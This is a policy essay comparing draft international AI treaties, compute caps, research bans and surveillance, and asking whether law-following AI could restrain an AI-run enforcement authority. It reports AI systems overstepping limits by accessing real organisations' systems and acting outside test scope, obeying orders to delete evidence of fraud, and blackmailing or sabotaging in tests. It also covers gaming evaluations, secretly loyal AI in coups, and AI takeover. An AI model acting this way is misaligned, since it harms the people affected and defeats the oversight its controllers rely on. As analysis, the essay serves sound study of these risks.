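Forethought's draft treaty, which borrows Intelsat's interim terms, would have the new organisation build the most advanced AI itself, through companies it hired. Members' votes would depend on how much they invested, and the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. The American plan of 1946 would likewise have had an international authority develop atomic energy itself.

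The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A in mid-2026 as part of a scenario called *AI 2040*. Plan A is a policy plan and has no treaty clauses. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China would declare their computing facilities and pause all new training while they negotiated. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would then move nearly all AI chips to licensed data centres that each side's auditors could inspect.

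Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, which takes a vast number of arithmetic operations. Both draft treaties use the number of operations as a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be.

| | Scher and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Governments register every large cluster | No register |
| Inspection | Continuous, at every registered site | Oversight of large training runs |
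| Training | Ban above 10^24 operations; approval needed from 10^22 | Approval needed above 10^27 |
| Research | Ban on work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train | No ban |
| Penalties | Loss of chips, sanctions, sabotage, military strikes | Exclusion from AI-related trade |
| Appeal | To the Executive Council | None |
| Exit | Twelve months' notice and surrender of large clusters | No clause |
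| Expiry | None | New terms due five years after human-level AI, or in 2045 if sooner |
| Amendment | Consent of the Executive Council | Two-thirds of votes |

### Who acts, and who hears an appeal

Under the MIRI draft, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s and move it to a declared site. The H100 is a common AI chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would update its register every 90 days and could not move AI chips without the technical body's approval. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

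A company that wanted to train a medium-sized model (10^22 to 10^24 operations) would have to show its code and data to the technical body. It would also need written approval from an American and a Chinese on-site inspector, either of whom could refuse. The company itself could not appeal, though its government could raise a dispute.

Researchers would have somewhat more protection, because national agencies would impose the penalties for forbidden research and national courts could hear the cases. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think American courts would presume that a scheme to classify AI research was unconstitutional and would require the government to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. But researchers in China could not count on a court to overrule their government.

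Disputes between governments would go to the Executive Council, which can act only by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection on its own soil. No other country could do this unless the two admitted it to the council. The council could also amend the agreement without a vote of the other members, who could only make recommendations. This would let the United States and China decide together what powers the authority has over most other countries.

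The widest power belongs to individual members. Any member with "credible evidence" of a serious violation could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on hardware. These should be a last resort and must be proportionate, but the council would review them only afterwards. Under the draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

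Countries that never joined or later left could face the same attacks. A departing state would also have to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. An exit clause normally protects members from an abusive central authority, but under this one a country that left would still be bound by the organisation's rules. The rules would still apply because a single country outside them could build what the agreement is meant to prevent.

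Forethought's draft would put the United States in a similar position. Punishing a country or amending the treaty would require two-thirds of the votes, but the organisation could change the 10^27 limit as methods improved. That change is not on the list of major decisions, so it would apparently need only a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself.

Plan A is vaguer about who decides what to prohibit. The essay *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* points out that the plan describes in detail how the two powers could disable each other's chips, but has no procedure for making that decision. In the scenario, governments stop a practice when most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better proposal.

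### A cap that has to fall

A cap on training has a flaw that the older designs did not have to deal with. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a fixed cap permits more dangerous models every year. Scher and colleagues assume that the necessary computing falls to a third each year. To keep preventing the same thing, a cap of 10^24 would have to become, after *t* years,

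10^24 / 3^*t*.

After five years that is 10^24 / 243, or about 4 × 10^21.

The assumed rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, who studied language models up to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. If the trend continued for five years, the computing needed would fall by a factor of about 20 at the slow end of that range and about 4,000 at the fast end.

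| Time for the necessary computing to halve | Fall in five years | Equivalent of a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 20-fold | 5 × 10^22 |
| 8 months | 181-fold | 6 × 10^21 |
| 5 months | 4,096-fold | 2 × 10^20 |

A threefold annual improvement, which is close to the middle row, is still a reasonable working figure. The current rate may well be higher, because AI systems now do part of the research. Forethought considers an extreme case in which efficiency improves 100,000-fold in one year. The cap would then have to fall to 10^19, which a single H100 could reach in about three hours.

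Even at the threefold rate, the number of machines that matter grows quickly. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster anyone could keep unregistered, would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. They would reach 4 × 10^21 in three days, and a single H100 would do so in 48 days. To restore the original two years, the authority would have to lower the limit on unregistered hardware to about a fifteenth of one H100, which high-end gaming cards already exceed.

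In practice a gaming card would be a poor substitute, since it has less memory and linking many of them over the internet is slow. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of the leading models. But if a leading model takes 10^26 operations, a run of that size would take 10^23, which is well under the original cap but about 24 times the cap that would be needed five years later.

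Plan A also considers the risk that someone could train AI on consumer devices. It estimates that training one leading model this way would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, too many for anyone to use secretly. If production of these devices seemed likely to double, the plan would limit it through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. After five years of threefold annual improvements, however, training the same model would take only 0.02 to 0.04 percent of today's devices.

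Better training methods also make hidden chips more dangerous. Plan A estimates that 98.5 percent of existing AI chips would be traced. A thousand missing H100s would need twelve days to train a model with 10^24 operations today, but five years later they could train an equally capable model in about 70 minutes. The authority would then have good reason to search smaller and smaller buildings.

The MIRI draft would allow most of this growth without an amendment. The head of the technical body could lower the training cap or the cluster limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, and the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Lowering the training cap gives the authority more power because the cap restricts everyone else, whereas Clark and Sohn's numerical caps restricted what the authority itself could raise or spend.

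### Controlling research

The drafters know that a falling cap would eventually bring ordinary computers under inspection. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and think it would be wrong to try. They would restrict research mainly to avoid this, since the cap could stay where it was if methods stopped improving.

A partly successful ban would still help a lot. If it reduced the annual improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, the cap would have to fall by a factor of only 2.5 over five years. Over twenty years it would have to fall by a factor of 38, so a halt lasting decades would still need a much lower cap by the end.

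But the ban requires power over people and ideas rather than machines. It covers better training methods, ways of spreading training across many sites, and advances in making or designing AI chips. Governments would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. A division of the technical body could change what the ban covers, subject to the council's veto, and the drafters want it to be able to add approaches to AI unlike today's.

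How many people this affects depends on where the division draws the line. Scher and colleagues think that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models, and that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. The main AI conferences attract about 70,000 people, and the relevant hardware companies employ about a million. Millions or tens of millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI. The draft provides for interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. These measures are manageable for 5,000 people, but if a small team with ordinary computers became dangerous, they would have to cover millions, which would be a very different kind of power.

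Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to publication and would require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that many firms in several countries could keep up and none could dominate. The authority would then not have to police scientific journals, but every published improvement would also help anyone with hidden chips.

Both powers might have to cover the use of models as well as their training. The MIRI draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to do much to advance AI research. It warns that if models capable of this already existed, controls on their use would have to be more invasive. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so an agreement signed today would probably need some of those controls from the start.

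### Why weapons material is easier

Mark and Scher suggest that if chips are like fissile material, advances in algorithms are like nuclear science. The comparison with chips works fairly well at present, because inspectors could watch a few factories much as they watch enrichment plants. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

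Research has reduced the computing needed for AI much faster than the plutonium needed for a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since said that four are enough for a weapon, a reduction of about a third since 1945. If the requirement had fallen as fast as the computing needed for AI, it would have dropped to about 25 grams within five years, and inspectors would have had to look for amounts of plutonium that fit in a thimble.

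Nuclear control has not always been narrow either. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in private, and international inspectors gained wider access after the Gulf War. But inspectors can mostly leave physics teaching alone, because knowing how to build a bomb is of little use without fissile material.

Chips also have far more legitimate uses than plutonium. To keep countries outside the agreement from building their own supply, the MIRI draft would require approval to sell them even non-AI chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which include the main processors in nearly all current phones and laptops.

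### Privacy and scope

Scher and colleagues answer the worry about scope mainly with exemptions. Individuals rarely own sixteen H100s, small training runs would need no permission, and research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain free. To protect privacy, inspectors could not remove data from a training site, the technical body would log access to sensitive files, and military data centres could have less intrusive checks. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse the system, but think an unrestricted race would concentrate power much more.

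One clause weakens the privacy protections by requiring the technical body to pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A company in Brazil that opened its training data to inspectors would have to assume that both governments could read whatever the inspectors recorded.

Astral Codex Ten, defending Plan A, compares the plan's rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies that handle these medicines must register and submit to inspections, but most people hardly notice. The blog estimates that chip-making, now about as heavily regulated as the average American industry, would become more regulated than 95 percent of American industries. It accepts that the plan's ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, is a real loss of freedom.

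The comparison with Xanax fits the making and sale of chips better than their use. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that governments would have physical access to readable data passing through AI data centres, at a time when most business, engineering and politics might depend on AI. Plan A would let some consumer services delete conversations immediately, but the essay reports that services with this guarantee would be limited to 100,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 100 billion for services without it. If operators used both allowances in full, the guarantee would cover about one millionth of the computing. The essay adds that nothing in the plan would stop the United States or China from dropping the guarantee later.

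A co-author replied that the plan would still work without the open-weight ban and with much more private use. He also argued that surveillance would be worse under every alternative the team had considered except a complete and permanent pause. The first point matters more for the authority's scope, because it means the plan's least popular powers may not be essential.

Supporters also call Plan A "trustless", meaning that neither side has to rely on the other's good faith. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that both would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the rules for classifying what they found. The classification rules are the hardest to verify, because a camera can show that a cluster is running, but somebody has to decide whether its work counts as medical research or as a step towards superintelligence.

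## Which checks on power would AI remove?

An authority over AI would probably use AI to enforce its rules, and an authority over nuclear material or pathogens might too. It would then depend less on its members' officials, and that dependence has been the material limit with the best record so far. Every government needs soldiers and police to use force, officials to carry out its decisions, and workers and taxpayers to pay for them, and any of these people can refuse. Watching everyone has also been too expensive, and rivals or members can fight back. AI could weaken all of these checks. Some of the weakening is already visible in 2026, but most of it is projection.

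### Soldiers and police who refuse

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Some commanders refused his orders, many soldiers moved slowly, and within hours enough legislators got inside to vote against martial law. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says the refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

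Even dictators depend on people like those soldiers, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how AI could end that dependence. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. A developer could train systems that seem lawful but secretly serve one person, and have each generation of AI build the same loyalty into the next. A few people could also gain exclusive access to the best AI for hacking, planning and weapons design.

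Armies could end up with overly obedient machines without anyone planning a coup. An army buying robot soldiers would want them to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief. If war were close, it might deploy them before anyone had settled which takes priority when they conflict. Even a partly automated army could be enough for a coup, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

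The equivalent for a world authority would be a peace force made up of machines. Clark and Sohn capped the number of people in their peace force, but that cap would not limit the number of drones. The force's mix of nationalities would not protect anyone either if one control room commanded every drone.

No army has replaced its soldiers in this way, but AI has greatly reduced the number of people needed to choose targets. The US military's Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, gathers intelligence and proposes targets. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before.

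In earlier exercises, an American army corps used Maven to match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, while the corps used 20 soldiers, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. The army wants to help a commander handle 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared them equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

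A smaller staff also has fewer people who might object. If each person has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing or reporting an unlawful order, at least one person in a staff of 2,000 almost certainly will, but the chance falls to 18 percent in a staff of 20 (1 − 0.99^20). Real soldiers influence one another, so their choices are not independent, and a single objector may not stop an operation. Even so, a commander planning something illegal would prefer the smaller team.

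One of the first day's strikes hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, where a UN mission reported 157 deaths. The extent of AI's role is disputed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. In *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had properly updated after the site changed.

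The strike looks like a mistake, and nobody involved appears to have wanted to refuse an order, so it provides little direct evidence about disobedience. But a procedure can still require human approval when the people giving it no longer have time to check what they approve. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said that the systems had mostly worked as programmed and that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up.

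### Officials, strikers and taxpayers

Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, as with the American federal ban on cannabis. Forethought estimated in 2025 that by 2030 a leading AI company might be able to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. If a world authority had such systems, a charter that limited it to 30,000 employees would restrain it very little. The authority could use them to read every laboratory's records and prepare every prosecution, though it would still need people or machines to make arrests.

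Rules also work differently in practice when officials can enforce them completely. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police usually ignore this, but Tesla recalled the software in 2022 because American regulators could see that every car was doing it. Lawmakers write many rules assuming that officials will use some discretion. If AI removed that discretion, an authority's practical power could grow a great deal without any change to its list of powers.

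Bullock and colleagues also warn that automated agencies tend to concentrate decisions among very few people. A government run mainly by AI officials is still a projection. A US government inventory begun in 2023 listed more than 1,000 uses of AI, mostly to process data or advise human officials. AI agents have become much more capable since then, and Forethought cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president and for targeting in Iran.

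Taxpayers have some influence because the government needs their money. States that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens, and Forethought expects a similar effect if governments come to rely on taxing a few AI companies. The United States is far from that point, since income and payroll taxes supplied more than four fifths of federal revenue in 2025. Strikes would also lose most of their force if AI could do the strikers' work.

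A world authority could stop depending on others for money sooner than a national government could, because it would have no taxpayers. Member states could restrain the weapons inspectorate by withholding their contributions. But an authority that built advanced AI and sold its services, as a project on the Intelsat model might, could fund itself without those contributions.

### The cost of watching everyone

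In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16 million people, or one for every 180. A world authority with the same ratio would need about 46 million.

AI could do much of the reading for very little. Suppose everyone on Earth produces 10,000 words of messages and recorded speech a day, which is about 13,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At ten cents per million tokens, the price of a cheap model in 2025, reading all of it would cost

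8.2 billion × 13,000 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 ≈ $11 million a day,

or about $4 billion a year. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2024.

Before it could read people's messages, the authority would have to obtain them. Many are encrypted, although inspectors at AI data centres might get access to a good share. If the system wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each day, it would produce 8.2 million false leads daily. That would be a serious problem for a government trying to catch criminals, but it might not matter to one that only wanted people to be afraid.

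People can use AI to hide as well. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race in which governments use AI to make society easier to monitor, while citizens and companies use it to set up complicated finances and false identities. They think the volume of activity by billions of AI agents could also hide a lot. Nobody knows which side would win, and it may depend on who has the better models. Forethought notes that a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War has already brought surveillance, along with autonomous weapons, to the attention of Congress.

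### From the first AGI project to a world government

Members and outside rivals could still resist an authority that had automated its soldiers and officials. In the three-member game, members needed more patience when resistance did them more harm, and an automated force would probably increase that harm. If one project had far better AI than everyone else, resistance might become impossible.

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could remove checks on power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Whoever builds it first must decide what it will obey, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say, including over changes to the rules. If the AGI then improved itself very quickly, the board would control systems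 far more capable than any human. MacAskill and Hadshar think the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, stop anyone else from developing similar AI and "bloodlessly disarm all other military powers". The board would decide whether to share that power.

Anthropic, a private company, already has a small version of such a board's authority. It publishes a "constitution" that sets out how its Claude models should behave. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall* (2026), the political economist Andy Hall calls it "enlightened absolutism, written down" and points out that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it at will.

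MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether the first project will rule the world, because AI progress might hit bottlenecks, competitors might catch up, or the AI itself might take over. The project is more likely to dominate if AI improves suddenly and keeps improving for a long time, and if the project needs little from outsiders. A company is the least likely to succeed because its own government could seize it. If a single country ran the project, other countries would threaten to go to war or cut off its chip-making supplies unless they got a copy of the AI.

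They hold the following preferences weakly, and only as ways to prepare for this scenario.

| Preference | Their reasons |
|---|---|
| Governments lead the project | Company boards are not designed for political power, and a chief executive could outwit or ignore them |
| Several governments share control | If one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it |
| Only democracies have votes | The United States would probably reject global democracy, and support for strongman rule is lower in the likely members |
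| The terms are interim, with a date for new ones | Designing a world government is very hard, and people could do it better later with AGI's help |
| Votes are fixed and weighted | A country could otherwise gain votes by multiplying its population, including digital citizens, and equal votes would favour small states |
| Outsiders get benefits and assurances | They might otherwise steal the AI, cut corners on safety or attack |

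Sharing control of the project among governments strengthens its internal checks but weakens the external ones. The note acknowledges that a coalition would have more military power than a single country, could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer rivals to oppose it. If the internal checks failed, the external ones would be less able to replace them.

MacAskill and Hadshar defend the restriction to democracies partly by counting the people represented. Going from one ruler to 100 million voters increases that number by eight orders of magnitude, while going from a few hundred million to eight billion increases it by only about one more. This is a fair way to compare the diversity of moral views but a poor way to judge consent, because most of humanity would live under a government they had no vote in, like people in the colonies under Streit's union.

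Interim terms are also a weaker safeguard here than they were for Intelsat, which needed other countries' ground stations. A project that could do without other countries would have little reason to give up anything when those terms were due to end. The note concedes that fixed votes have a similar problem, because the weights could become very unfair as populations change.

### The four-leader calculation

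In a footnote, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a forum copy of the note, use what they call a very simplified model to show why several governments are safer than one. Suppose that at any time there is a 20 percent chance that a democracy's leader has authoritarian impulses or worse. If one leader controls the AGI, the chance of an attempt at autocracy is 20 percent. If *n* leaders would all have to agree, it is 0.2^*n*, which for four leaders is

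0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16 percent.

The calculation assumes that leaders become authoritarian independently of one another. But a war, a terrorist campaign, a political movement that wins elections in several countries, or an AI adviser they all use could push all of them the same way. One reader of the forum copy objected that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. National elections might then merge into a single contest over who controls the world authority.

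Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a shared crisis, in which each leader's probability of seeking autocracy rises to 80 percent. For the overall figure to stay at 20 percent, the probability at other times must be about 13.3 percent. The chance that all four seek autocracy is then

0.1 × 0.8^4 + 0.9 × 0.133^4 ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 percent.

That is about 26 times the original answer, although each leader is no more dangerous. The risk also returns whenever the leaders change. If a new set takes office every five years, there will be twenty sets in a century.

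| How the four leaders are related | All four seek autocracy at a given time | At least once in twenty sets of leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.16% | 3% |
| Shared crisis one time in ten | 4.1% | 57% |
| Always alike | 20% | 99% |

These figures measure how often all four leaders would want autocracy. Courts, parliaments and voters could still stop them. But the original calculation also assumes that all four leaders have to agree. Forethought's draft treaty would give the United States 52 percent of the votes, so *n* would be one for any decision by simple majority. For a decision that needed two thirds, the United States would need only one partner holding 15 percent.

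Voting rules would not help much if one member could run the AI without the others. Four governments might vote jointly on the use of AI systems that were all in one country's data centres, but that country could seize them. The other governments would need some physical or technical means of preventing this.

### Would conquest become possible again?

Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have blocked a route to a world state. A decisive lead in AI would reopen it if whoever held the lead could remove the threat of retaliation. They might do so by finding every submarine and mobile missile, disabling the systems that command them, or shooting down whatever was launched.

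The attacker would have to disarm its victim almost perfectly. If the victim has 100 warheads and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all of them is only 37 percent (0.99^100). At 99.9 percent per warhead it is 90 percent, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing at least one city. A cyberattack might disable every weapon through the same flaw, but it might also fail against all of them, and the attacker could not rehearse it on the real target. MacAskill and Hadshar call their list of powers speculative and do not explain how the disarming would work.

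The war with Iran shows how far present systems are from this. American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader on the first day and had struck 13,000 targets within a month. O'Connor reports that nearly nine months later Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked sailing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. A much more capable AI might also plan a better war, so Iran's resistance in 2026 isn't evidence that a country could hold out against a superintelligence.

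A project with such a lead might be able to dominate other countries without a war. Nuclear weapons deter invasion, but they offer little defence against a foreign power that has bought up a country's industries, persuaded its voters or made its hospitals and power grid dependent on AI that it can switch off. If a decisive lead is achievable at all, this route looks more plausible than a disarming strike.

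Fear of conquest could be dangerous even if conquest stayed impossible. If a nuclear power expected that a rival could disarm it in two years, it would have a reason to threaten war now. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want outsiders to have credible assurances, although a promise not to use overwhelming power is hard to make believable.

### Slow adoption, rival AI and citizens' tools

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change much more slowly. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, other countries would probably have time to respond before one project dominated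 the world, and governments would need human officials for many years.

Bullock and colleagues describe a case that fits this view. An AI system identified fraudulent firms for a tax department, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. But the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up.

But armies at war adopt technology faster than tax offices do, as Maven shows. An authority could also become hard to resist by automating only its targeting, inspections and records. Slow adoption has its own danger, because governments could gradually replace the people who are able to refuse orders, without any single step alarming the public.

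Members with their own advanced AI would be a stronger safeguard. Forethought thinks a small group would still find it hard to seize a country if everyone had similar capabilities, and recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, but *Mythos and AI enabled coups* argues that competitors will soon have models with the same hacking abilities, and that open models will eventually have them too. It adds that this spread would let smaller groups cause serious disruption.

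To limit AI, the MIRI draft would stop members from training systems they might need to check the authority. A charter could forbid the authority to use any model that its members could not also run. This would keep the authority and its members closer in power, but it would be unwise for models that can design pathogens, because each extra copy would increase the risk of theft.

AI could also help citizens watch the authority. Forethought points out that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than human officials, because the systems write out much of their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can search. Volunteers could use AI to track new orders and contracts and to request government documents. Seizing power usually requires secrecy, so it is harder when the public is well informed. These tools would work worst in military and intelligence agencies, where the records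 are secret and contracts often require AI companies to keep no data.

Citizens who discover an abuse also need a way to stop it. South Koreans learned of the martial law order from live broadcasts, and thousands went to the parliament. Many of the soldiers they confronted there were reluctant to use force. Machines ordered to clear the building might have used it more readily.

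## Could limits be built into AI-run enforcement?

An AI would obey every order only if someone had built it to. The designers of a world authority could train its AI to refuse unlawful orders, divide control of the AI among the members, or give the members their own AI systems to check the authority's work. These measures would replace some of the resistance that soldiers, officials and rivals now provide. How well they worked would depend on who could retrain the authority's AI, seize its computers or deceive the members' systems.

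### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents in government should be loyal to their superiors only within the law. They call agents without that restraint "AI henchmen". Earlier writers on law-abiding machines expected programmers to translate a few rules into code. Current models can read statutes and court rulings in ordinary language, so an agent could look up the applicable law, track changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The government would test each agent before using it and reject any that broke the law too readily.

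Punishment after the event would do much less, because an AI agent has no fear of prison. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a note to stop a prisoner's medicine, which ruins the prisoner's eyesight. An American prisoner could sue a human warden, but might have nobody to sue if the warden were an AI. A world authority could be even harder to hold liable. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010 and about 10,000 people died, but American courts dismissed the victims' case because the UN has legal immunity.

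*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) extends the idea to agreements between states. An AI agent would follow its government's instructions unless they violated a particular treaty. The weapons inspectorate's AI could likewise refuse any search that the charter did not allow. The umpire problem would remain, because somebody would still have to rule on what the charter meant.

A ruler could get around such an agent by retraining it, changing the law or taking over the court that interprets the law. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* adds that clever AI systems will find gaps in any body of law, and that using them is legal by definition.

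A commander might get around an enforcement agent's built-in limits by lying to it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. If a commander deliberately gave an enforcement agent the same false information, even a strictly law-abiding agent might attack a real government, believing the attack was an exercise.

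Models also differ greatly in how readily they refuse. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a fictional chief executive ordered AI agents to delete messages that were evidence of fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 obeyed in all ten runs, Grok-4 in half, and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. These models date from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the best current systems. But given this spread, a ruler who wanted an obedient model could probably find one, so a charter would have to control which models the authority may use.

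### How well trained-in rules hold

Some training carries over to situations unlike those in the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional situations that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Extra training data | Misbehaviour in the tests |
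|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Examples in which the AI also explained its values | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much data of that kind | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The advice resembled the tests least and needed one twenty-eighth as much data as the largest set of examples. Kutasov and colleagues think it worked because the model learned reasons as well as correct behaviour. Training on close copies of the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without removing much of it. If a government published its test for lawful AI, developers would be tempted to train their models on close copies of it.

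The model also misbehaved more in tests where the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. An authority would probably give its enforcement system its own name and instructions, so it would need to repeat the tests with that name and those instructions.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the narrower kind of training, on situations resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models.

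Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, still took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a British government hacking test. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the usual safeguards. Nobody had ordered the model to exceed the test's scope, so an authority would have to worry about AI choosing unlawful methods as well as people giving it unlawful orders.

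Even if AI agents rarely obeyed unlawful orders, a persistent ruler could still find a version that worked. If an agent had an independent 1 percent chance of obeying each version of an order, a ruler who tried 100 versions would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one obeyed (1 − 0.99^100). Forethought proposes that governments log all their use of AI and automatically report suspicious behaviour to an oversight body. This could expose the ruler after the first few refusals.

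### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies already allow outside inspection on a small scale. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which may publish independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

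METR's published reviews show how much a review depends on access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

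METR's reviewers saw extensive private data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. A world authority's charter could copy those terms. The authority could then keep the location of a pathogen store secret, and members would still know if an inspector's conclusion depended on something they could not see.

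The companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, whereas bank examiners have legal powers. A world authority's members would need a legal right to place evaluators wherever the authority trained or ran its AI, and probably the power to suspend a system if it refused to admit them.

### Auditors that fail together

Members could also use their own AI systems to read the authority's records, even if there were too many for people to read. When Anthropic searched for more cases like the four break-ins, it scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. One person spending ten minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 850 working years.

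But Anthropic's first search, which also relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts containing one of the four incidents. The company found them while preparing files for METR, so an outside inspector can improve an audit just by asking for the records. The search was also less independent than members would want, because Anthropic used Claude to check Claude.

Adding auditors helps only if they do not make the same mistakes. Auditors built from the same model might all overlook the same thing, and auditors that read one another's reports might copy an error.

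Suppose, for example, that three auditors each have a 2 percent chance of approving bad work. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve it in 0.0008 percent of cases (0.02³). If the first auditor's mistake raises the chance to 40 percent for each of the other two, the figure is

0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32 percent,

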